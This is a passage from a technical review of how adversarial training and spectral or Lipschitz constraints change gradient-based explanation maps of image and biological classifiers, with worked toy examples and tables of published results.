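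A gradient can lie along the data and still not be a correct explanation, because changing the background also turns one plausible photograph into another. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the class, from distractors, which carry none, and prove that the best possible classifier has no gradient on distractors. To test whether adversarially trained networks come close to this, they added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the ratio between the two was much larger for an adversarially trained network. On a dataset where every part of the image carries some information about the class, even the ideal classifier's map would highlight everything.

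### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts give (1, 0) in the two-input example, because the off-data direction there is also one of the inputs. They give different results when the second input is half the first, so that the training examples are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The table shows the weights after long training starting from (0.1, 0.5) with a small budget.

| Training | Second input always 0 | Second input copies the first | Copy at half strength |
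|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.62, 0.76) |
| ℓ2 attacks | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| ℓ∞ attacks | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.7) | (1, 0) |

In the last column, training against ℓ2 attacks gives weights in the same proportion as the data, so the gradient has no off-data component, but it is not especially sparse. Training against ℓ∞ attacks puts all the weight on the stronger input. This makes the gradient sparse, but moving the input by (−0.5, 1), which is off the data, lowers the output by 0.5. When one input is an exact copy of the other, every split of the weight between them has the same ℓ1 norm, so under ℓ∞ attacks the initial weights determine the split.

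The dual-norm account therefore predicts that sparsity depends on the type of attack, as Lunk and colleagues found. The off-data account does not explain that difference. It does predict that ℓ2 attacks bring gradients closer to the data, as Bordt and colleagues found, and that excessive regularisation makes gradients less meaningful as accuracy drops. Neither prediction follows from a preference for a small ℓ1 norm.

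The theories' assumptions hardly overlap. Lunk and colleagues' theorem requires data in every part of the input space, which rules out off-data directions. Srinivas and colleagues assume that the data occupy a thin part of the input space. Both mechanisms can operate in the same network, and probably do for ℓ∞ attacks on photographs.

DNA would allow a cleaner test, because its off-data direction is known exactly. Suppose the letter A at some position raises the output by 4 compared with any other letter. The gradients (3, −1, −1, −1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both describe this effect and give identical predictions on every real sequence. The first has the smaller ℓ2 norm (3.46 against 4) and no off-data component. The second has the smaller ℓ1 norm (4 against 6), but its average of 1 across the four letters is off-data. If both accounts are right, training against ℓ2 attacks should make the four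 gradients at each position sum to nearly zero, and training against ℓ∞ attacks should often leave a nonzero sum that Majdandzic and colleagues' correction would still have to remove.

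## What adversarial training does to explanations in experiments

The first evidence that adversarial training changes explanations came from visual inspection. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues observed that explanations of adversarially trained image classifiers emphasise features that people can perceive. In 2019, Zhang and Zhu reported that these explanations follow an object's overall shape, while those of ordinary networks follow texture, which small disturbances easily alter. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) describe both studies in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, but point out that earlier work in this area mostly used small images and relied on a few example explanation maps.

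Adversarial training usually makes explanation maps sparser, easier to read and more stable when the input is perturbed. Its effect on how faithfully the maps reflect what the network uses varies with the network, the data and the strength of the attack. Example maps can show that explanations look better, but stability and faithfulness each need their own measurements.

### Sparser maps that people prefer

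Bhusal and colleagues compared three networks on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes). One network had ordinary training, one had ℓ∞ adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus an extra block that smooths its activations. The attack budget was 0.1 of the pixel range for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for ImageNette. The researchers averaged the maps' scores over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

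Each table cell lists results for ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. Lower output-side scores mean more stable maps.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 → 79.9 → 80.3 | 90.9 → 80.5 → 80.8 | 96.3 → 70.8 → 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 → 67.7 → 66.8 | 4.8 → 54.3 → 53.9 | 1.6 → 12.2 → 13.5 |
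| Gini index, gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Gini index, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.66 → 0.67 |
| Output-side score, gradient | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 |
| Output-side score, integrated gradients | 7.26 → 9.19 → 8.56 | 4.25 → 4.48 → 4.36 | 5.56 → 5.60 → 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in all six comparisons. Sparsity increased a lot for gradient maps on the two datasets of small images and only slightly on ImageNette, where the attack budget was about 25 times smaller. This fits the theory that training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm in proportion to the budget. ImageNette also had the largest drop in accuracy, so a network can lose a lot of accuracy without its maps becoming much sparser.

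The 65 students who rated gradient maps saw ten images from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, each with maps from all three networks. On the five-point scale, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

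These results support the claim that the maps look better. But the best average ratings were only a little above the middle of the scale, and some students described the adversarially trained networks' maps as "sharper but incomplete". Legible maps can also mislead, as students put more trust in the classifications of networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate.

### Stability depends on what one divides by

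Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images from three datasets and found that the explanation maps of ordinary networks changed most on all three. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing improved them further. Moshe and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNette with integrated gradients. Their measure of the largest change in the map near an image fell from 0.0233 to 0.0001 for PreResNet10 and from 0.635 to 0.060 for VGG19.

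By contrast, adversarial training made all six output-side scores worse. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. But the formula for relative output stability would give a worse score even if the maps had not become less stable, for two reasons.

The formula divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training may have reduced. On CIFAR-10, the score for gradient maps rose by 9%, so if the logits changed even 10% less after adversarial training, the maps would have changed slightly less too. Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio, so their results don't show whether this happened.

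The other reason is sparsity. The formula divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original attribution, which is close to zero for most pixels in a sparse map. For example, adding 0.1 to both entries of the maps (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.01) gives relative changes of (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 10), so the sparser map scores about 45 times worse for the same absolute change. Some of the apparent trade-off between sparsity and output-side stability may therefore come from the formula.

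### A block that smooths activations

Bhusal and colleagues designed their smoothing block after analysing a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w·x)w, and when the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

(largest |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Saliency maps should therefore be more stable when the function's slope changes slowly. The model is too simple to support any further conclusion, because its gradient always lies along w. After rescaling, its saliency map is the same for every input, ignoring sign, whereas the pattern of a deep network's map varies with the input.

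The block first blurs each channel of an intermediate layer's activations with a small Gaussian filter, so that a value isolated at one position spreads to its neighbours. A learned layer then mixes the blurred channels at each position. The block adds the result to the original activations, which keeps the fine detail available to later layers.

For gradient maps, smoothing recovered about 65% of the output-side stability lost to adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and about 79% on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10 it recovered almost none, with the score changing only from 2.55 to 2.54. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper reports the smoothed network's score as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. This difference of 0.20 is almost as large as the 0.23 that adversarial training had added.

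The block's placement made little difference either. On CIFAR-10, the score was worse than for ordinary training by 0.21 with the block after the network's first stage, 0.23 after the second, 0.24 after the third and 0.22 with no block. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter gave the best gradient score on Fashion-MNIST (10.01, better than ordinary training) but a very poor score for integrated gradients (11.94). The students' preference for smoothed maps is therefore stronger evidence for the block than the block's effect on output-side stability.

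### Stability under retraining and deliberate attack

Retraining the same kind of network can also change its maps. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random initial weights, with a tenth of the training data exchanged for test data, and compared their maps for the same images. Adversarial training made the two maps more similar. The version that penalises a mix of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm increased similarity the most, as the researchers had expected.

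Their experiment also exposed a weakness of structural similarity as a stability score. A sparsified form of SmoothGrad scored well on it, but the brightest regions of the paired maps were in different places. Two mostly blank maps score as similar wherever their few bright pixels are. Measuring the overlap between the top-ranked pixels avoids this problem, and adversarial training increased that overlap too.

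An attacker can also search for a tiny change to the image that alters the map but not the prediction. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for the change that turns the map furthest from its original direction, while penalising changes in the network's log probabilities. Their sensitivity score is 2 sin(α/2) minus that penalty, where α is the angle by which the map turns. The score compares directions, so rescaling the whole gradient doesn't affect it.

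They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on ImageNette:

| Training | Sensitivity of the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% |
| Adversarial | 0.21 | 78% |
| Explicit penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 84% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% |
| Smoother activation function, swapped in after training | 0.00 | 10% |

If the penalty is negligible, these sensitivities correspond to turns of about 35 degrees for ordinary training, 12 for adversarial training and 6 for a large learning rate. Results varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary network. The last row shows that stability scores can mislead, because that network's maps were the most stable of all even though its 10% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes.

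The learning rate affects stability through the shape of the loss. If a weight is at a distance d from the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η leaves it at a distance of |1 − ηh| × d, which is greater than d whenever ηh exceeds 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight can't settle in a valley with a curvature above 20, and a larger rate lowers that limit. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that lower curvature in the weights leads to lower curvature in the input, assuming that training is close to convergence and that a ratio involving each layer's activations and weights doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Intuitively, the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a function that changes little when the weights shift slightly tends to change little when the inputs do.

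This complicates comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training. An ordinary network trained at a higher learning rate had steadier maps and higher accuracy than the adversarially trained one, so some of the advantage of adversarial training may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. The learning rate probably doesn't explain Moshe and colleagues' result, though, because their adversarially trained networks used lower rates than the ordinary ones, which by this account should have made the maps less stable.

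The gains often don't carry over to attention maps, which people use to explain transformers (networks in which each part of the input draws on the others with varying weights). The softmax function makes these attention weights sum to 1. An attack can shift nearly all the weight from one image patch to another if the weights can concentrate on a single patch, but it can't change them much if they have to stay nearly equal. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that large learning rates allow more concentrated attention, which makes the attention map easier to attack even as the gradient map becomes harder to attack. Replacing softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1 restored the benefit, but only with some activation functions.

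### Dependence on the settings of the explainer

An attribution map also depends on the settings of the method that produces it, such as how much noise SmoothGrad adds. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found many attribution methods highly sensitive to these settings. In some cases, changing only the random seed changed the explanation. Explanations of robust classifiers varied less than those of ordinary ones.

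The rippled function used earlier, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), shows how this can happen. At x = 0, SmoothGrad returns a slope of about 5.4 with noise of 0.01 and about 1 with noise of 0.1. Both settings are valid because each describes the function at a different scale. If training flattens the ripple, both return 1. Agreement between settings is therefore some evidence that the function is smooth, but it doesn't show that the map identifies the features behind a decision.

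Bansal and colleagues also found that this sensitivity doesn't appear in the average accuracy scores that researchers commonly report for explanations. Two settings can do equally well over a whole dataset and still give conflicting maps for one image. The reduction in sensitivity therefore helps someone who needs to explain a single decision.

### Faithfulness in removal tests

Removal tests of faithfulness give mixed results. The table shows Bhusal and colleagues' scores for ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. Higher scores mean more faithful maps.

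| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.31 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.49 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.38 |

Adversarial training raised the score for both kinds of map on CIFAR-10 and for integrated gradients on ImageNette. It left the gradient score unchanged on ImageNette and lowered both scores slightly on Fashion-MNIST. The scores also depend on how sensitive each network is to missing pixels, because the test measures the drop in that network's output. Removing random pixels from each network's inputs would show how much of the difference comes from the maps.

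Moshe and colleagues measured the correlation between a feature's attribution and the effect of removing that feature. They compared adversarial training with two penalties. One shrinks the input gradients of all the logits. The other, their own method, adds random disturbances to each image and penalises the average change in every layer's activations.

| Training | PreResNet10: faithfulness | PreResNet10: accuracy | VGG19: faithfulness | VGG19: accuracy |
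|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.22 | 97% | −0.18 | 96% |
| Adversarial | 0.42 | 79% | −0.22 | 94% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.15 | 90% | −0.13 | 93% |
| Random-disturbance penalty | 0.46 | 90% | −0.08 | 93% |

Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust networks have more faithful explanations, but the VGG19 results don't support this for adversarial training. Adversarial training made VGG19's maps more stable and sparser but slightly less faithful. The attack budget was 8/255 for PreResNet10 and 4/255 for VGG19, so the weaker attack or the different architecture could explain the difference between the two networks' results.

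The random-disturbance penalty produced more faithful maps than adversarial training on both networks, so worst-case attacks may not be necessary for better explanations. But in a separate series of PreResNet10 runs, raising the penalty's strength from 60 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 93% to 78% as it increased faithfulness from 0.15 to 0.45.

### Retraining on the pixels that a map selects

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoid testing a network on unfamiliar, damaged images by training new networks on the altered images. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

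1. Train a network and rank each image's pixels by the size of its input gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If the new networks reach 80% on the top pixels and 60% on the bottom ones, the score is 20 percentage points. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

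Shah and colleagues applied the test to fully connected networks and ResNets on four image datasets, with k between 5% and 100% and five runs per setting. The gradients of ordinary networks ranked useful pixels higher on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but could fail badly on other datasets. The gradients of networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks passed consistently.

This is better evidence than a clean-looking map, but it doesn't directly test faithfulness. DiffROAR measures whether the chosen pixels help a new network predict the label, but the original network may have used other pixels. The test relies on the assumption that networks with the same architecture learn similar classifiers. The positions of the blank pixels can also reveal an object's outline to the new network.

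### Feature leakage

To find out why ordinary gradients fail, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for every class. In their examples, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

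They attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. For example, the gradient can highlight the top block of an image because other images have their digit there. They prove that this happens in networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer after ordinary training on a simplified version of the dataset.

A model with two inputs reproduces the effect. In every example, one input is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other is 0. Either input can be the informative one. The model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ fits every example, and its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. For the input (1, 0), half of the gradient map falls on x₂, which contributed nothing to the output.

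An attacker who can move each input by 0.2 lowers this model's output from 1 to 0.6. A second model does not respond to inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, and beyond that range its response grows with a slope of 1.25, so it still reaches 1 at 1 and −1 at −1. It fits the examples equally well, but the same attacker can lower its output only to 0.75, because moving x₂ by 0.2 has no effect. Its gradient at (1, 0) is (1.25, 0). Training against this attack would therefore favour the second model and remove the leak, although both models base their predictions on the same input.

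In the earlier two-input example, the leaking gradient accurately measured the output's sensitivity but was a misleading explanation of why the output was 1. In such cases, adversarial training brings explanations of sensitivity closer to explanations of the output itself.

### Shaping the map through the attack

Gong and colleagues derived attacks that penalise particular norms of the gradient. They tested these on EfficientNet classifiers for ImageNette and averaged each DiffROAR score over 27 measurements. The table shows some of their settings, with the penalty strength in brackets.

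| Penalty on the gradient | DiffROAR (percentage points) | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.81 | 0.47 | 89.0% |
| ℓ1 norm (0.01) | 2.95 | 0.57 | 90.5% |
| ℓ1 norm (0.05) | 2.12 | 0.62 | 84.1% |
| ℓ1 norm (0.10) | 1.97 | 0.66 | 78.9% |
| Whole patches (0.10) | 2.57 | 0.50 | 86.8% |
| Whole patches (1.00) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 83.8% |
| ℓ1 norm (0.01) and squared ℓ2 norm (0.05) | 3.24 | 0.57 | 87.7% |

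As the ℓ1 penalty grew, sparsity kept rising while DiffROAR fell back almost to the level of ordinary training. Tuning the attack for sparsity would therefore have selected the least informative of the three ℓ1 settings. The strongest patch penalty also produced sparser maps than ordinary training but scored worse on DiffROAR. However, all the scores are small, so the differences between neighbouring settings may not mean much.

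Adding the gradient norm directly to the loss failed to produce structured maps. This would be surprising if adversarial training were only a gradient penalty, as the first-order theory treats it. Gong and colleagues think the direct penalty failed because it is hard to optimise.

They also used artificial images in which some regions showed where the object was and others contained the features that distinguished its class. With the ℓ1 version of the attack, the maps found 65% of the distinguishing pixels, compared with 44% under ordinary training, and the share of marked pixels that were correct rose from 16% to 31%. But when the maps also had to separate the location regions from the background, the share of pixels found fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, and the share of marked pixels that were correct fell from 32.6% to 29.2%. The sparser maps gave less weight to the location regions, so whether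 they are better depends on whether an explanation should include location.

### Planted genes in simulated cells

The best evidence outside images comes from a biological task in which the key genes are known in advance. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Sadria, Layton and Bader, 2023) uses simulated data on the activity of 1,200 genes, including 65 predefined key genes, in 2,700 cells of nine types. A fully connected network learned to identify the cell type from gene activity with 98.2% accuracy.

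No standard attack budget exists for gene data, so the researchers chose one that lowered the classifier's accuracy without visibly breaking up the clusters of cells in a two-dimensional plot. They then trained the networks on the original cells and an equal number of attacked copies. The networks' accuracy under attack rose from as low as 30% to almost 100%.

Sadria and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including saliency maps and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions around one example. For most cell types, the methods found more of the key genes in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one. The six methods often disagreed, so the researchers also took the 20 highest-ranked genes from each and ranked those genes by how many of the lists they appeared in. This combined ranking found more key genes after adversarial training for almost all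 cell types.

Because several methods agree, the improvement is less likely to be an artefact of the gradient. The explanations may still be no more faithful, because the ordinary network may have ignored more of the key genes, as a network can ignore planted DNA motifs. The result may also not extend to other biological data, since adversarial training did poorly on the synthetic DNA task described later.

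Sadria and colleagues also analysed real cells from the mouse hippocampus. Of the 59 genes that ranked highest for the various cell types, 50 were already known to play a role in that cell type or in the development of neurons. This makes the rankings plausible, but we would need the same count for an ordinary network to tell whether adversarial training improved them.

### Units are easier to draw but hardly easier to understand

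People often study a hidden unit by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They start from noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation. With an ordinary network, this tends to produce meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly, much like adversarial examples. An adversarially trained network has fewer directions in which meaningless pixel changes strongly raise the activation, so the generated images should be clearer.

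*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether such images help people. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The references were either generated images or real photographs. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

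With generated reference images, participants did substantially better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one. They also did significantly better on it than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, a much older design. With real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Even for the robust ResNet-50, real photographs helped far more than generated images.

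Adversarial training therefore improved a method of depicting units without making the units much easier to understand. If the robust network's units had matched human concepts better, people should also have done better with real photographs. The two-photograph task was also easy, because it used the images that activated each unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply with less extreme pairs.

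### A better explanation or a different network

Adversarial training could produce a cleaner map without changing which features the network uses, or by making it switch to features people recognise more easily. The BlockMNIST result is evidence for the first possibility. The square pattern carries no information about the class, so both networks had to use the digit, but only the adversarially trained network's gradient highlighted the digit alone.

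Photographs are different because they contain many features that predict the class. Zhang and Zhu's observation suggests that ordinary networks use texture and robust ones use shape. If so, a faithful map would be scattered across the textured areas for the ordinary network and follow the outline for the robust one, and neither explanation would be better. The drops of 10 percentage points or more in the accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues report confirm that adversarial training changed the functions considerably, but they don't show which features changed.

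Gong and colleagues deliberately changed which features a network uses. They had maps of where bird experts looked when identifying species, and they designed an attack that discourages the network from using the areas the experts ignored. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency maps and in the gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Before this training, the saliency maps covered the bird's whole body. The closer match with the experts doesn't show that those earlier maps were wrong, because the network may have been using the whole body at that point.

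A robust network's map therefore can't explain the decisions of an ordinary network, even if both were trained on the same photographs. Someone who wants to rely on the cleaner map has to use the robust network for the predictions too, and accept whatever accuracy it has lost.

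## Spectral normalisation and other Lipschitz constraints

Adversarial training limits how much a network's output can change near the training examples. Spectral methods restrict the weights to limit how fast the output can change anywhere. They do this by limiting the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. The limit can remove slopes that the data leave undetermined, but it doesn't keep a saliency map stable, and batch normalisation can cancel it.

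### The spectral norm of a weight matrix

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W,

σ(W) = max over h ≠ 0 of ‖Wh‖₂/‖h‖₂

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other vector is a combination of these two perpendicular ones, so W stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of W, and the larger one is its spectral norm.

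For large matrices, power iteration gives a quick estimate of the spectral norm. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by the transpose of W. Each round magnifies the most-stretched direction more than the others, so the vector turns towards it. W stretches the starting vector (1, 0) by a factor of 2.24. After one round the vector is (5, 4) and the factor is 2.98, and after two rounds the factor is 3.00. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so one round per step is enough if each step reuses the vector from the previous step.

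Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, used the spectral norm as a penalty. They minimised

average loss + (λ/2) Σ σ(Wˡ)²

where the sum runs over the layers l. With batches of 4,096 examples, this gave higher test accuracy than no regulariser, weight decay or adversarial training in all four of their comparisons. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better in two of the four.

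Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead divided each weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W), which fixes the norm at 1. They used this to stabilise the training of networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. The penalty affects the weights in the same way for any data, whereas normalisation restrains the most-stretched direction by an amount that depends on the data.

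The table shows the effect of four methods on the example matrix. For the first two, it shows one training step that shrinks the largest singular value by a tenth.

| Method | Singular values, starting from 3 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.7 and 0.9 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 2.7 and 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.33 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1 and 1 |

Yoshida and Miyato prefer their penalty to weight decay because weight decay shrinks a layer's response in every direction and may lose information about the input. Some of the experiments below use orthogonalisation, which sets all the singular values of a layer's weight matrix to 1 and is a stronger constraint than spectral normalisation.

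For convolutions, both papers arrange the weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and take the norm of that matrix, which can differ from the norm of the convolution itself. For example, a filter that adds two neighbouring pixels has the weights (1, 1), whose norm is 1.41, but it doubles every value in a uniform row of pixels. After its weights are divided by 1.41, the layer can still stretch its input by a factor of 1.41.

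### A bound for the whole network

A ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any input x. Within that region, each ReLU either passes a value on or sets it to zero, which amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. For L layers, the network's local slope is the product

D^L W^L … D² W² D¹ W¹

No D can lengthen a vector, and each W can lengthen it by at most its spectral norm. So the slope at any input is at most

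σ(W^L) × … × σ(W²) × σ(W¹)

and the network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed this product. If every layer has a norm of 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does.

The Lipschitz bound also holds far from the training examples and in every direction in input space. Mixup doesn't constrain directions that lead away from the data, and gradient penalties act only at the points where training computes them.

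The product of the layers' constants can be a very loose bound, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by ⅓, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 3 × 3 = 9. For ten such pairs, the bound is about 3.5 billion. Units that the ReLU switches off widen the gap further. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that finding the exact constant is NP-complete. No known method can do it efficiently for every network, so researchers use the product instead.

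### Smaller gradients are not clearer maps

Multiplying a network's output by 0.1 divides its Lipschitz constant by ten but doesn't change the predicted class or, after rescaling, the saliency map. A smaller Lipschitz constant is therefore not evidence of a clearer map.

A Lipschitz constraint affects the saliency map only if the network can't satisfy it by scaling alone. If the network needs all the sensitivity the constraint allows to fit the labels, it can't also be sensitive to inputs that don't help it fit them.

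*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) compared Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on all layers with a version that leaves out the last one. On a toy problem with four training points, penalising every layer mostly shrank the last layer and barely moved the decision boundary, while penalising only the hidden layer moved the boundary further from the training points. On MNIST digits, leaving out the last layer also increased the distance to the nearest misclassified input more and reduced accuracy less. Yang and colleagues didn't measure explanations, but shrinking the last layer leaves the pattern of an explanation map unchanged for the same reason that it leaves the boundary in place.

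### The two-input example under spectral constraints

The linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 has a single row of weights, so its spectral norm is the length of that row, √(w1² + w2²). For the training examples (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with labels 1 and −1, the penalised loss is

(w1 − 1)² + (λ/2)(w1² + w2²)

This is ordinary weight decay, which is lowest at w2 = 0. With λ = 0.01, the strength Yoshida and Miyato used, w1 ends at 0.995. But at a learning rate of 0.1, w2 shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so it takes about 3,900 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

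Hard normalisation gives the model

f(x) = (w1·x1 + w2·x2)/√(w1² + w2²)

The output for (1, 0) can reach 1 only if w2 is 0, because the norm in the denominator includes w2. Any weight on the useless input therefore reduces the slope available for the useful one. Training reduces the useless input's share quickly at first, then more slowly as the output approaches 1.

Miyato and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the normalised layer by a learnable constant. This lets the model raise its output without removing w2. If the constant starts at 1, the model ends up slightly worse than it does under plain training.

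| Training | Gradient after 20 steps | Gradient after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.99, 0.50) | (1, 0.5) |
| Spectral-norm penalty, λ = 0.01 | (0.99, 0.49) | (0.995, 0) |
| Spectral normalisation | (0.96, 0.28) | (1, 0) |
| Spectral normalisation with a learnable scale | (1.00, 0.57) | (1, 0.57) |

The success of hard normalisation also depends on the size of the labels. If they were 0.5 and −0.5, the model would need a slope of only 0.5 on x1. Because the gradient's length must be exactly 1, the slope on x2, the useless input, would be √0.75, or 0.87, and x2 would get 63% of the map. The penalty avoids this problem because it sets no minimum length. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, a larger output for the correct class always lowers the loss, so leftover slope is less of a concern.

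### Batch normalisation cancels the constraint

The earlier two-input example showed that batch normalisation cancels any change in the overall size of the weights before it. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes such scaling as "immediately absorbed by the normalizer".

Weight decay on those weights still changes the effective learning rate, according to *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017). Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so each gradient step is four times as large relative to the weights.

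Much the same applies to a spectral-norm penalty, which a network can bring close to zero by shrinking all the weights before a normaliser. The two-input model with a normaliser still folds to x1 + 5x2, as it did under weight decay.

With several units, the penalty can still affect training indirectly. One step on the example matrix changes its first row from (2, 1) to (1.85, 0.85), which lowers the ratio of the second weight to the first from 0.50 to 0.46. A normaliser undoes the change in size but not the change in ratio. However, the penalty no longer limits the slope of the finished network.

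Hard normalisation divides all the weights of a layer by one number, and a normalisation layer that follows cancels this too. Srinivas and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to the convolutions of a ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation, and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gradient of the loss had an average length of 23.9, compared with 19.7 for standard training, and accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 77.4%. They suggest that the batch-normalisation layers compensated for the constraint.

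Limiting the network's slope therefore requires constraining batch normalisation too. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each unit by a fixed factor, and its spectral norm is the largest of these factors. When Srinivas and colleagues forced this norm to 1, training often diverged or failed to start. They instead gave the norm of each batch normalisation layer a learnable upper limit γ and penalised log γ.

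### Curvature and the stability of maps

Even under a strict Lipschitz limit, a gradient attribution map can change completely between two almost identical inputs. For example, the function f(x) = max(x1, x2) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). The output is 1 at both points, but all the attribution has moved from x1 to x2.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound, proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant, on how much the saliency map can change. The bound applies to the absolute change in the gradient, so dividing the network's output by ten makes the bound ten times smaller. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the map is no more stable relative to the gradient's magnitude.

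What matters is how quickly the gradient changes relative to its own length. Srinivas and colleagues measure this with normalised curvature,

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖₂/(‖∇f(x)‖₂ + ε)

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying f by a constant changes the numerator and the gradient's length by the same factor, so C stays the same apart from the effect of ε. If the input moves by a small distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r × C(x) times its length. With a curvature of 271, moving the input by 0.001 could change the gradient by up to 27%. With a curvature of 25, the limit is 2.5%.

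The layers' slopes do play a part in the curvature of the whole network. For a chain of functions of one variable, f₁ to f_L, the chain rule gives

|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| × (product of |fⱼ′| over the layers j before i)

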